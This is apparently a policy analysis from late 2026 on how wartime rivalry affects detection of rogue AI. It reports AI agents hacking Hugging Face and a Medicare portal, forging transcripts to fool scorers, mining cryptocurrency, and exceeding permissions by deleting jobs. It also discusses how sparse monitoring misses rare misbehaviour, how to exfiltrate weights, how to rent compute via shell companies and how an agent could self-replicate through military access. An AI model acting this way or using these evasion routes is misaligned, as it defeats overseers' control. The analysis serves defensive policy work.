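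METR had the same problem when it began studying the incident with GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed OpenAI to switch the filters off. Both cases ended well because the investigators had other options. A hospital or a small utility might lack the processors to run a large open-weight model and have no contact at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) later added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved defenders wider use of its models. A government preparing for cyberattacks could arrange such access in advance for thousands of organizations, which could then use it against any kind of intruder.

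Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced stolen passwords and tightened the rules on what may run on its systems. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests the weekend may have slowed the response, although the company does not say so.

Wartime alertness would probably have made more difference here than at OpenAI. Staff on duty all weekend could have cut the agents off on Saturday night, more than a day before they copied the company's private source code. The staff would have had to act quickly, because the agents had a list of everything on one group of servers less than eight hours after their first command.

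### Two companies, one incident

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose AI was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research network. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an AI trying to stay hidden would have had an obvious reason to do so.

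The next day, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company said it had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they took about a day to put it together.

The state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had recognized its own agents only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI had said in July that its security team discovered the activity internally. Both statements are partly true. Six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's tool caught the agents, but for a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Without the evidence from Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn how far its agents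 had gone.

Other victims had less to do with the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user of another service that OpenAI did not name. The agents used both accounts to help with the attack, and OpenAI identified the second from evidence in its own systems. A government trying to find every machine a rogue AI had used would need many small companies to keep logs and share them quickly.

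### When the records are false

Some of the agents had falsified the transcripts of their work because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them to check how they had reached an answer. METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed several cases that it knew about.

All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and in the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But METR could not rule out forgeries too good for it to notice. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors read different records from the ones METR received.

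If an agent could change its own transcript, the transcript is only the agent's version of events. Investigators need to compare it with other records, preferably from machines that the agent never controlled. In this case they could use the messages on the board and Hugging Face's logs. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that sent them. It concluded that its collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The check suggested that few agents were missing, but it could not confirm that every entry was true.

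The agents did not try to falsify their written reasoning, and often described the forgery openly in it. METR does not know why, but suggests that they may have learned in training that scorers do not read it. Investigators should not count on this openness continuing, since a model that expected people to read its reasoning might be more careful.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack. METR caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident that it would have. The FBI had a similar problem when Robert Hanssen, the spy it was looking for, could follow the search. An investigator could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to another company's model.

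Outsiders can check only some of this. OpenAI allowed METR to publish at most 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. US congressman Casar (2026) complained in September that the company had not released the logs he had requested.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI discovered another break-in only by reviewing old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data.

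Nobody seems to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had found it by August 12 while reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

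For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach, or at least had not recorded it, and it took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. The breach was therefore about three months old when it reached the prime minister's office. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He made the breach public in late September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information. Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

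A government on a war footing might have read its email sooner, but that would have saved only a day or two out of three months. A legal duty to report such breaches immediately could have saved most of the 29 days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days unless Services Australia had spotted the agent itself. Even in wartime, a health statistics portal would be a much lower priority for extra protection than power stations and military networks. The agent apparently set up no lasting access, so a later search of the server for intruders might have found very little.

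As with the Venona cables, OpenAI could find the breach only because it had kept the records. If a rogue AI were running on somebody else's machines, its developer would have no such records.

In another case earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees admitted they had known for weeks. Other companies could not look for the same behavior on their own sites until they heard about it.

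### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An ordinary firewall caught an AI agent before any of these incidents. *Let It Flow*, a paper published in December 2025, describes the incident and introduces the agent, ROME. Its developers trained it on servers at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

The cloud company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside hacker, but the traffic kept returning at irregular intervals. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code.

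The model had diverted processors from its own training to mining. It had also opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone control the server remotely. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks. The researchers regard the behavior as a side effect of training by trial and error. This is the closest case here to an AI gathering resources for itself, although nothing in the account suggests it had a plan for the money.

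The firewall flagged the traffic without any information about who was responsible, which supports the premise that defenses built against human enemies also work against software. The researchers took longer to find the cause because they first suspected hackers rather than their own model. Wartime alertness would have added little to the detection, which worked in peacetime, and fear of foreign hackers might have made the team slower to suspect its own model.

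### Agents that were not trying to last

These agents were mostly trying to finish a task or raise a score, and they did little to hide from people. The OpenAI agents scanned the network, crashed a service that others depended on, and left tens of thousands of messages where staff could find them. A more patient AI could have avoided much of this. Earlier in the year, METR's Frontier Risk Report had judged that agents could not keep a large rogue deployment hidden from an active investigation. The July incident is consistent with that judgment, because OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face within about a day of investigating the July 19 alert.

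In some ways, though, conditions favored the agents. They were taking a hacking test, so behavior that would have looked alarming almost anywhere else had an innocent explanation. OpenAI had also removed safeguards that it uses in its products. In its later experiments, adding the instructions and supporting software from those products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

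Removing the agents was also harder than noticing them, even though they were not trying to survive. On July 20 OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By July 23 the company's staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running. On July 19, the same day that agents set off the alert, others based on a different model were active in a separate test. These agents had regained administrator control without breaking in again, by using key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and nobody had removed.

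## Does rivalry between states secure AI laboratories and computing power?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. It could not have shut down an agent that had copied its weights to someone else's server. AI laboratories guard their weights mainly against human thieves, and those who work for foreign governments are the hardest to stop. By the end of 2026, rivalry with China had not made the leading American laboratories secure enough to stop these state-backed thieves. The rivalry had led to tighter controls on advanced chips, but those controls depend on whether a customer is Chinese, so they would do little to help find a rogue AI.

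### Five levels of protection

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from the research organization RAND (2024), which consulted more than 30 experts from government, security companies and AI laboratories. RAND defines each level by the strongest attackers it should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
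|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, logs of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Tracking of every copy of the weights, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processors that protect the weights while using them |
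| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024, RAND thought level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought level 3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

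### What the laboratories have achieved

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. This means the companies could probably keep out a criminal gang but not skilled hackers working for a government.

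Anthropic's own documents are consistent with this. In its February 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its protections were not meant to stop states or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An AI agent that helps to run those systems would fit this description. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, says that Anthropic still excluded both groups in August and said that no leading developer could stop them.

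The laboratories have adopted a few measures from higher levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, notes that Anthropic lets employees' devices run only approved software, which is a level 4 measure. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, but through network settings rather than the hardware that level 4 requires.

Suppliers can be a way around these protections. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could do only because they did not have the model's weights.

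Rivalry has not led most Chinese laboratories to guard their weights. Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about are open-weight and unprotected, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. Better laboratory security would therefore mainly contain the most capable closed models.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data is probably the measure against spies that would work best against a rogue AI, because nobody has to recognize the thief. If the weights take up *W* bits and the connection carries *b* bits a second, copying them out takes at least

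*T* = *W* ÷ *b*

seconds. The table assumes that a leading model takes up 2 terabytes. The second row is a model the size of the one that made the three-hop chain in the tests by Air and colleagues.

| What leaves | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits | At 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 19 days | 185 days |
| Small model (54 gigabytes) | 7 minutes | 12 hours | 5 days |
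| Research notes (1 megabyte) | Under a second | Under a second | 8 seconds |

These times apply only if the AI can use the whole connection. If it had to hide its data among legitimate traffic and could use only 1% of a 10-megabit connection, copying out the leading model would take about five years.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, would build such a limit into the hardware, so that it would hold even if nobody noticed the attempt. Staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if a model is much larger than the output people need from it.

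That is a reasonable assumption for a research cluster but a doubtful one for a popular product. If a service sends 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 simultaneous users, at four bytes a token, its total output is 20 megabytes a second. An AI that took over that whole stream could send out 2 terabytes in about 28 hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

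No practical limit would stop the research notes in the last row from getting out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the methods behind an advanced model can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A leak to a spy matters a great deal, because the spy's government can use the methods to train its own model. But an AI that got only its notes out would need somebody with a large computing cluster to build a new model from them, and the new model might not share the original AI's aims.

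### An AI that already works inside

Other measures would do much less against an AI because they are meant to keep outsiders from posing as employees. Anthropic's February report lists ten controls on its weights, including physical security keys for logging in, a list of approved devices, and a rule that rejects sensitive commands from unapproved network locations. A hacker in another country with a stolen password would fail all three checks, but an AI agent that an employee had started on an approved machine could pass them without stealing anything.

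The rule that two people must approve access to the weights would still obstruct such an agent. So would segmentation, unless the agent's job requires access to the segment where the weights are.

Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat. They believe that defenses against states would also protect against much of this threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to AI.

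The obvious alternative is to monitor what agents do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal of keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. According to the commentary on its August report, the company checked all the written reasoning from common agent programs and a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools.

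If the company decides independently whether to check each request in that last group, the chance that it checks none of an agent's *n* harmful requests is 0.998^*n*, or about 82% for 100 requests and 14% for 1,000. Light sampling may therefore catch an agent that misbehaves constantly, like those in the Hugging Face attack, but would probably miss one that acts rarely. A harmful request may also look harmless when the company checks it.

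Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in 2026 too. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Some precautions against spies could make an AI harder to monitor. To reduce outgoing data, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the protected network. Monitors would then have to run inside that network, or they would lose one of the best signs of misbehavior. A similar problem already exists with Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of its model for national security work. Its users must hold at least a Secret clearance and work on accredited networks, but Anthropic's February report acknowledged that the company, which knew the model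 best, did not monitor how they used it.

### Racing and the fear of theft

Competition can weaken laboratory security by leaving less time for it. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate all the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026 it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, but had done little work on the physical security a real version would need. The task force behind the draft standard wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so the AI that most needs this protection may arrive a year or two before laboratories can provide it.

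A laboratory that waits for better security may also lose its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 security for every developer whose AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up. However, Anthropic declines to promise this on its own, because developers with weaker protections would then determine how fast AI development moves.

Haste also encourages companies to give their agents wide permissions, since an agent that must stop and ask for approval gets less done. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company was monitoring neither the employee's use of AI nor these agents, so it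 found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no records to confirm it. The commentary does not attribute the incident to competition, but a company in a hurry is more likely to leave outdated instructions in place.

On the other hand, rivalry gives laboratories a strong reason to fear theft, because a stolen model could wipe out a lead that cost billions of dollars. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. People who have worked against foreign intelligence services know how patient and well funded those services are, which should also help them plan for a patient AI.

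A laboratory has reason to pay for protection when the loss it prevents exceeds the cost. Suppose a program costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%. It pays for itself only if a theft would cost the laboratory more than $10 billion. A laboratory that would lose $5 billion from a theft would refuse, even if the rest of the country would lose another $50 billion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes this argument about level 5, where each further layer costs much more and most of the benefit goes to society. It recommends that governments share the cost. Rivalry between states makes this spending easier to justify to taxpayers, and some of the protections it funds would also obstruct a rogue AI.

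Rivalry could also lead a government to prefer weaker security, because the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose depends on rivals being able to sabotage each other's AI projects. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favors this arrangement should advise against level 5 security, so that rivals can use cyberattacks and are less tempted to use missiles.

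So far, laboratories seem to have responded to the fear of theft mostly with measures that hardly slow research, such as security keys, better logs and experienced staff. Isolated networks and narrow permissions would most restrict an AI already inside, but they slow research much more. A company can still choose to delay a model for security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in November Anthropic postponed a model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. But six weeks is short compared with the years needed to build secure facilities, and the reported reason was hacking by AI rather than spying by China.

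### Tracking the chips

An AI that got its weights out would still need processors to run them. A 2-terabyte model needs at least ten processors with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, so a leading model would be harder to hide than the small ones in the replication tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, adding features that report a chip's location and confirming that obsolete chips are out of use. Investigators looking for a rogue AI would need a list of places with suitable computers, and this tracking would produce one. Rivalry between states helps by giving the agencies that enforce chip controls a reason to compile it.

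The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could get around this by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips meant for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Chip controls can therefore slow an organization that needs a great deal of computing power, but they would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that wanted a few hundred processors.

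Smuggling makes the list incomplete. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips, PBS News reported. The admission is credible because it embarrasses Nvidia, but it doesn't indicate how many chips are missing. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason to avoid the police, so they would be unlikely to report an AI that rented or hijacked the chips.

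Location features would help to find smuggled chips, such as one sold to a company in Singapore but located in Shenzhen. If a chip stayed where it should be, they would not reveal that the wrong customer was using it.

### Renting through a shell company

Suppose a rogue AI hires a freelancer online to register a company in Estonia and act as its director. The company then rents 60 processors from a data center in Malaysia. To find out whether the November rule applies, the operator would check whether the customer is Chinese. The customer isn't, and 60 processors are unlikely to count as significant computing power, so the AI would pass without lying.

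A Chinese laboratory using the same disguise would have real connections to China, such as an owner in Beijing or engineers who log in from there, and a careful investigator might find one. The AI's company would have no such connections, though it might look odd in other ways, such as having no employees, no products or no director who could explain what the processors were for. A check designed to exclude Chinese buyers gives investigators no reason to look for those signs.

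Broader customer checks would come closer to finding the AI. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners. These checks would have identified the freelancer, a real person with a real passport. To get further, the cloud company would have to ask who was instructing the freelancer. An AI could also avoid a rule for foreigners by hiring an American to set up the company in the United States.

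Rules aimed at China would therefore probably not reveal such an AI on their own, though they could help once investigators had another clue. If investigators traced an attack to the Estonian company, they would find the freelancer's name in the data center's records, and the freelancer could tell them about any other companies the AI had paid for. To make discovery more likely, governments could require the same ownership and business checks for customers of any nationality who rent more than a few dozen advanced processors. That would burden thousands of honest small companies, and a patient AI could stay just below the threshold.

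### What supplier vetting looks for

Governments and large companies also vet their AI suppliers. Under the US guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adapt, reviewers should consider whether foreigners own, control or influence a supplier, and should inspect products for malicious code, hidden backdoors and counterfeit parts. Such a review might find a backdoor that an AI had planted, since it would look much like one planted by a spy. But a model with no foreign code, made by a loyal company, can still pursue aims that its developers did not intend.

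In 2026 the Pentagon designated an American company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

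The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

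The government's concern is partly relevant to rogue AI. If an AI took over its developer's systems, it could change the models that customers were using, so a customer running a fixed copy on its own machines would be safer. But that customer would lose the developer's monitoring and repairs, and isolating the copy would not help if it was already misaligned.

The reported dispute was about what Anthropic might do with Claude, not whether Claude might act on its own. The Pentagon could remove the risk it identified by switching to a supplier that accepted every use, without learning whether the new supplier's model was more trustworthy. To protect against a rogue AI, vetting would have to include tests of the model itself, such as whether it deceives its users or exceeds its permissions when it detects no monitoring.

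## What attack tools and access does mobilization create?

The agencies that warn companies about foreign hackers also break into foreign networks. To do so, they keep some software flaws secret instead of reporting them to whoever could fix them, and they leave hidden ways back into networks they have entered. North Korean and Russian hackers used one of these flaws, which had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), in two of the most expensive cyberattacks on record. A rogue AI could use a similar leak, although by 2026 the leading models could also find serious flaws on their own.

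### Why states leave flaws open

A zero-day can get an attacker into a network even if its staff have installed every available fix. According to *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026), the US government was among the earliest and heaviest users of zero-days. To keep a zero-day usable, a government has to leave hospitals and power companies at home vulnerable too, because they run the same software as the enemy and a published fix would reveal the flaw to everyone.

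States also prepare access in advance, as Volt Typhoon has done in American utilities. Breaking in can take months, so a service that waits for war may be too late. But other intruders can also find and use a backdoor. Juniper, a network company, built its firewalls with a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe the NSA had designed with a secret weakness. In 2012 intruders changed one number in Juniper's code, which would have let them use the weakness to read traffic encrypted by the firewalls. Juniper did not announce that it had found the change until December 2015.

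In the United States, several agencies decide together whether to keep a flaw secret or report it, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Daniel and Healey recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the process favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but a single flaw from the remainder can do enormous damage.

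### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine across a network without a password and without tricking anyone into opening a file. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools online. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix a month before the group published EternalBlue.

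| Date (2017) | Event | Days after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft releases the fix | 0 |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| May 12 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| June 27 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to restore them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. A security researcher largely stopped it on the first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

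Sandworm, the Russian military unit that attacked Ukraine's power grid, spread NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya looked like another ransomware attack, but victims had no way to recover their files. Besides using EternalBlue, it collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, so it also reached computers that had been patched against EternalBlue. It soon spread beyond Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk.

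The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) puts the two worms' combined damage at an estimated $14 billion and notes that both may have spread much further than their makers intended. The White House estimated losses from NotPetya at about $10 billion. These totals are rough because companies count lost business differently and many victims never report a figure.

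The NSA's secrecy accounts for only part of this damage, because the victims had also been slow to install a fix that was two months old when WannaCry struck. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, most of them would probably have had the fix by 2017. Its warning to Microsoft did help, since otherwise the leak would have come before any fix existed.

Both worms followed fixed instructions, so registering one web address was enough to stop WannaCry. A worm directed by a language model, like the one Guan and colleagues tested, could change its method when something blocked it.

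### The CIA's stolen tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of CIA hacking tools and manuals that it called Vault 7. The source was Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes.

CIA investigators estimated in an internal report that an agency employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it almost a year later. The investigators thought that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

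They also found that the hacking unit had prioritized building weapons over protecting its own systems. Its staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not separated from one another. An AI agent with an ordinary staff account in such a unit would have had little trouble copying the collection. A government rushing to build attack tools during a war could easily neglect security in the same way.

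### How long does a secret flaw last?

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, is the usual source for figures on secret software flaws. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, about 40% of which were still not publicly known. A secret flaw survived for 6.9 years on average, and building a working attack took a median of 22 days after the flaw was found (Federal Times, 2017).

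After a year, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of a given stockpile of secret flaws, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. At that rate, keeping a single flaw secret for a while would seem to do little harm, but a state with 50 should expect outsiders to find about three of them within a year. If the discoveries are independent, the probability that outsiders find at least one is 1 − 0.943^50, or about 95%.

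Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart's collection of flaws was small and perhaps unusual, and that they measured how often flaws became public. Critics of secrecy worry more that a rival service will find the same flaw and also keep it secret. People in the trade also disagreed about how long flaws last. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the flaws he had seen lasted about a year on average and three years at most.

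AI has since made flaws much easier to find. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*. That is more than the roughly 200 in RAND's collection, which covered 14 years and many products. But only three of the 271 warranted an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, so most were probably much less useful to an attacker than the flaws RAND studied. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited.

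Nobody knows what RAND's figures would be today. If AI made outside discovery ten times as frequent, for example, outsiders would find about 44% of a stockpile within a year instead of 5.7%. The effect could be larger for some flaws, because people who search with the same model are likely to find the same flaws.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer, expects software companies to use AI to fix flaws before anyone can exploit them, which would leave governments with fewer flaws to exploit (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). A government might then report more flaws, since a flaw that will stay secret for only a few months is worth less. It might also hurry to use flaws while they still work, leaving hidden access in as many rival networks as it can, and a government preparing for war would have a strong reason to do this.

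### AI in attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers broke the work into small tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding flaws, writing attack code, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People stepped in for only about four to six important decisions per campaign.

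Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed the hackers' accounts.

Models improved quickly after that. By July 2026 Anthropic was describing Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously in a wide range of software. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company initially limited the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). One way for a model to reach that level under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework is to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

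Restricting access to these models will not keep the skill from spreading. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, to find new vulnerabilities.

Attackers have also begun to use AI to find and exploit software flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack program that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker, a criminal, planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented the attack. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* adds that hackers backed by China, North Korea and Russia were also using AI to look for flaws.

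### How the tools could reach a rogue AI

A rogue AI could steal attack tools, learn during its training how to attack, or work inside a military system that already has access to other people's computers.

An AI could steal the NSA's tools without breaking into the agency. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. A state that uses its tools more often in a war gives its targets more chances to copy them, and an AI hiding in a targeted network could copy them too.

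An AI that can build its own attacks has less to gain from stealing them. When experts typically needed 22 days to build an attack, the figure RAND reported, a ready-made one saved weeks of work. A capable model may now need only hours. Stolen tools would be most useful to a weaker AI, or to any AI once defenders have fixed every flaw that models can easily find.

A hacking skill that a model learns in training lasts longer than a stolen tool. Microsoft's fix stopped EternalBlue on every computer that installed it, but no fix removes a model's general ability to find new flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test at the time. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists warned that some kinds of training may teach AI systems to get around safeguards that interfere with a task.

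Mobilization is only partly responsible for this skill. The NSA and two other US agencies link the leading models' effect on encryption to their ability to solve difficult mathematical problems, which companies would have developed without a war. A military program would be more likely to add practice at staying hidden, because an army would want stealth from an AI it sent into enemy networks. METR found in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies lacked this ability.

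An AI with privileged access would not have to break in. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, first had dedicated funding for AI programs in 2026. Google also signed a deal letting the Pentagon use its Gemini model in classified operations. These reports do not cover how much the models may do on their own.

Suppose Cyber Command assigned an agent to maintain its hidden access to 300 foreign networks. The agent would have the passwords to all of them and control the relays that disguise where its commands come from. If some of the networks had suitable processors, it could install copies of itself there without the owners knowing that anyone had broken in. An agent at an ordinary company would clearly be misbehaving if it logged in to strangers' servers, but this agent would be doing its job. Its supervisors could therefore mistake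 the copying for authorized work, much as OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning to a hacking test and let the test continue.

A military can reduce this danger by requiring a person to approve each operation and by keeping the passwords on a system the agent cannot read. There is no public evidence that an AI has misused such access. Still, this is probably the most dangerous of the three possibilities. It also depends most on mobilization, because no civilian company has a legitimate reason to maintain secret access to hundreds of foreign networks.

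### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

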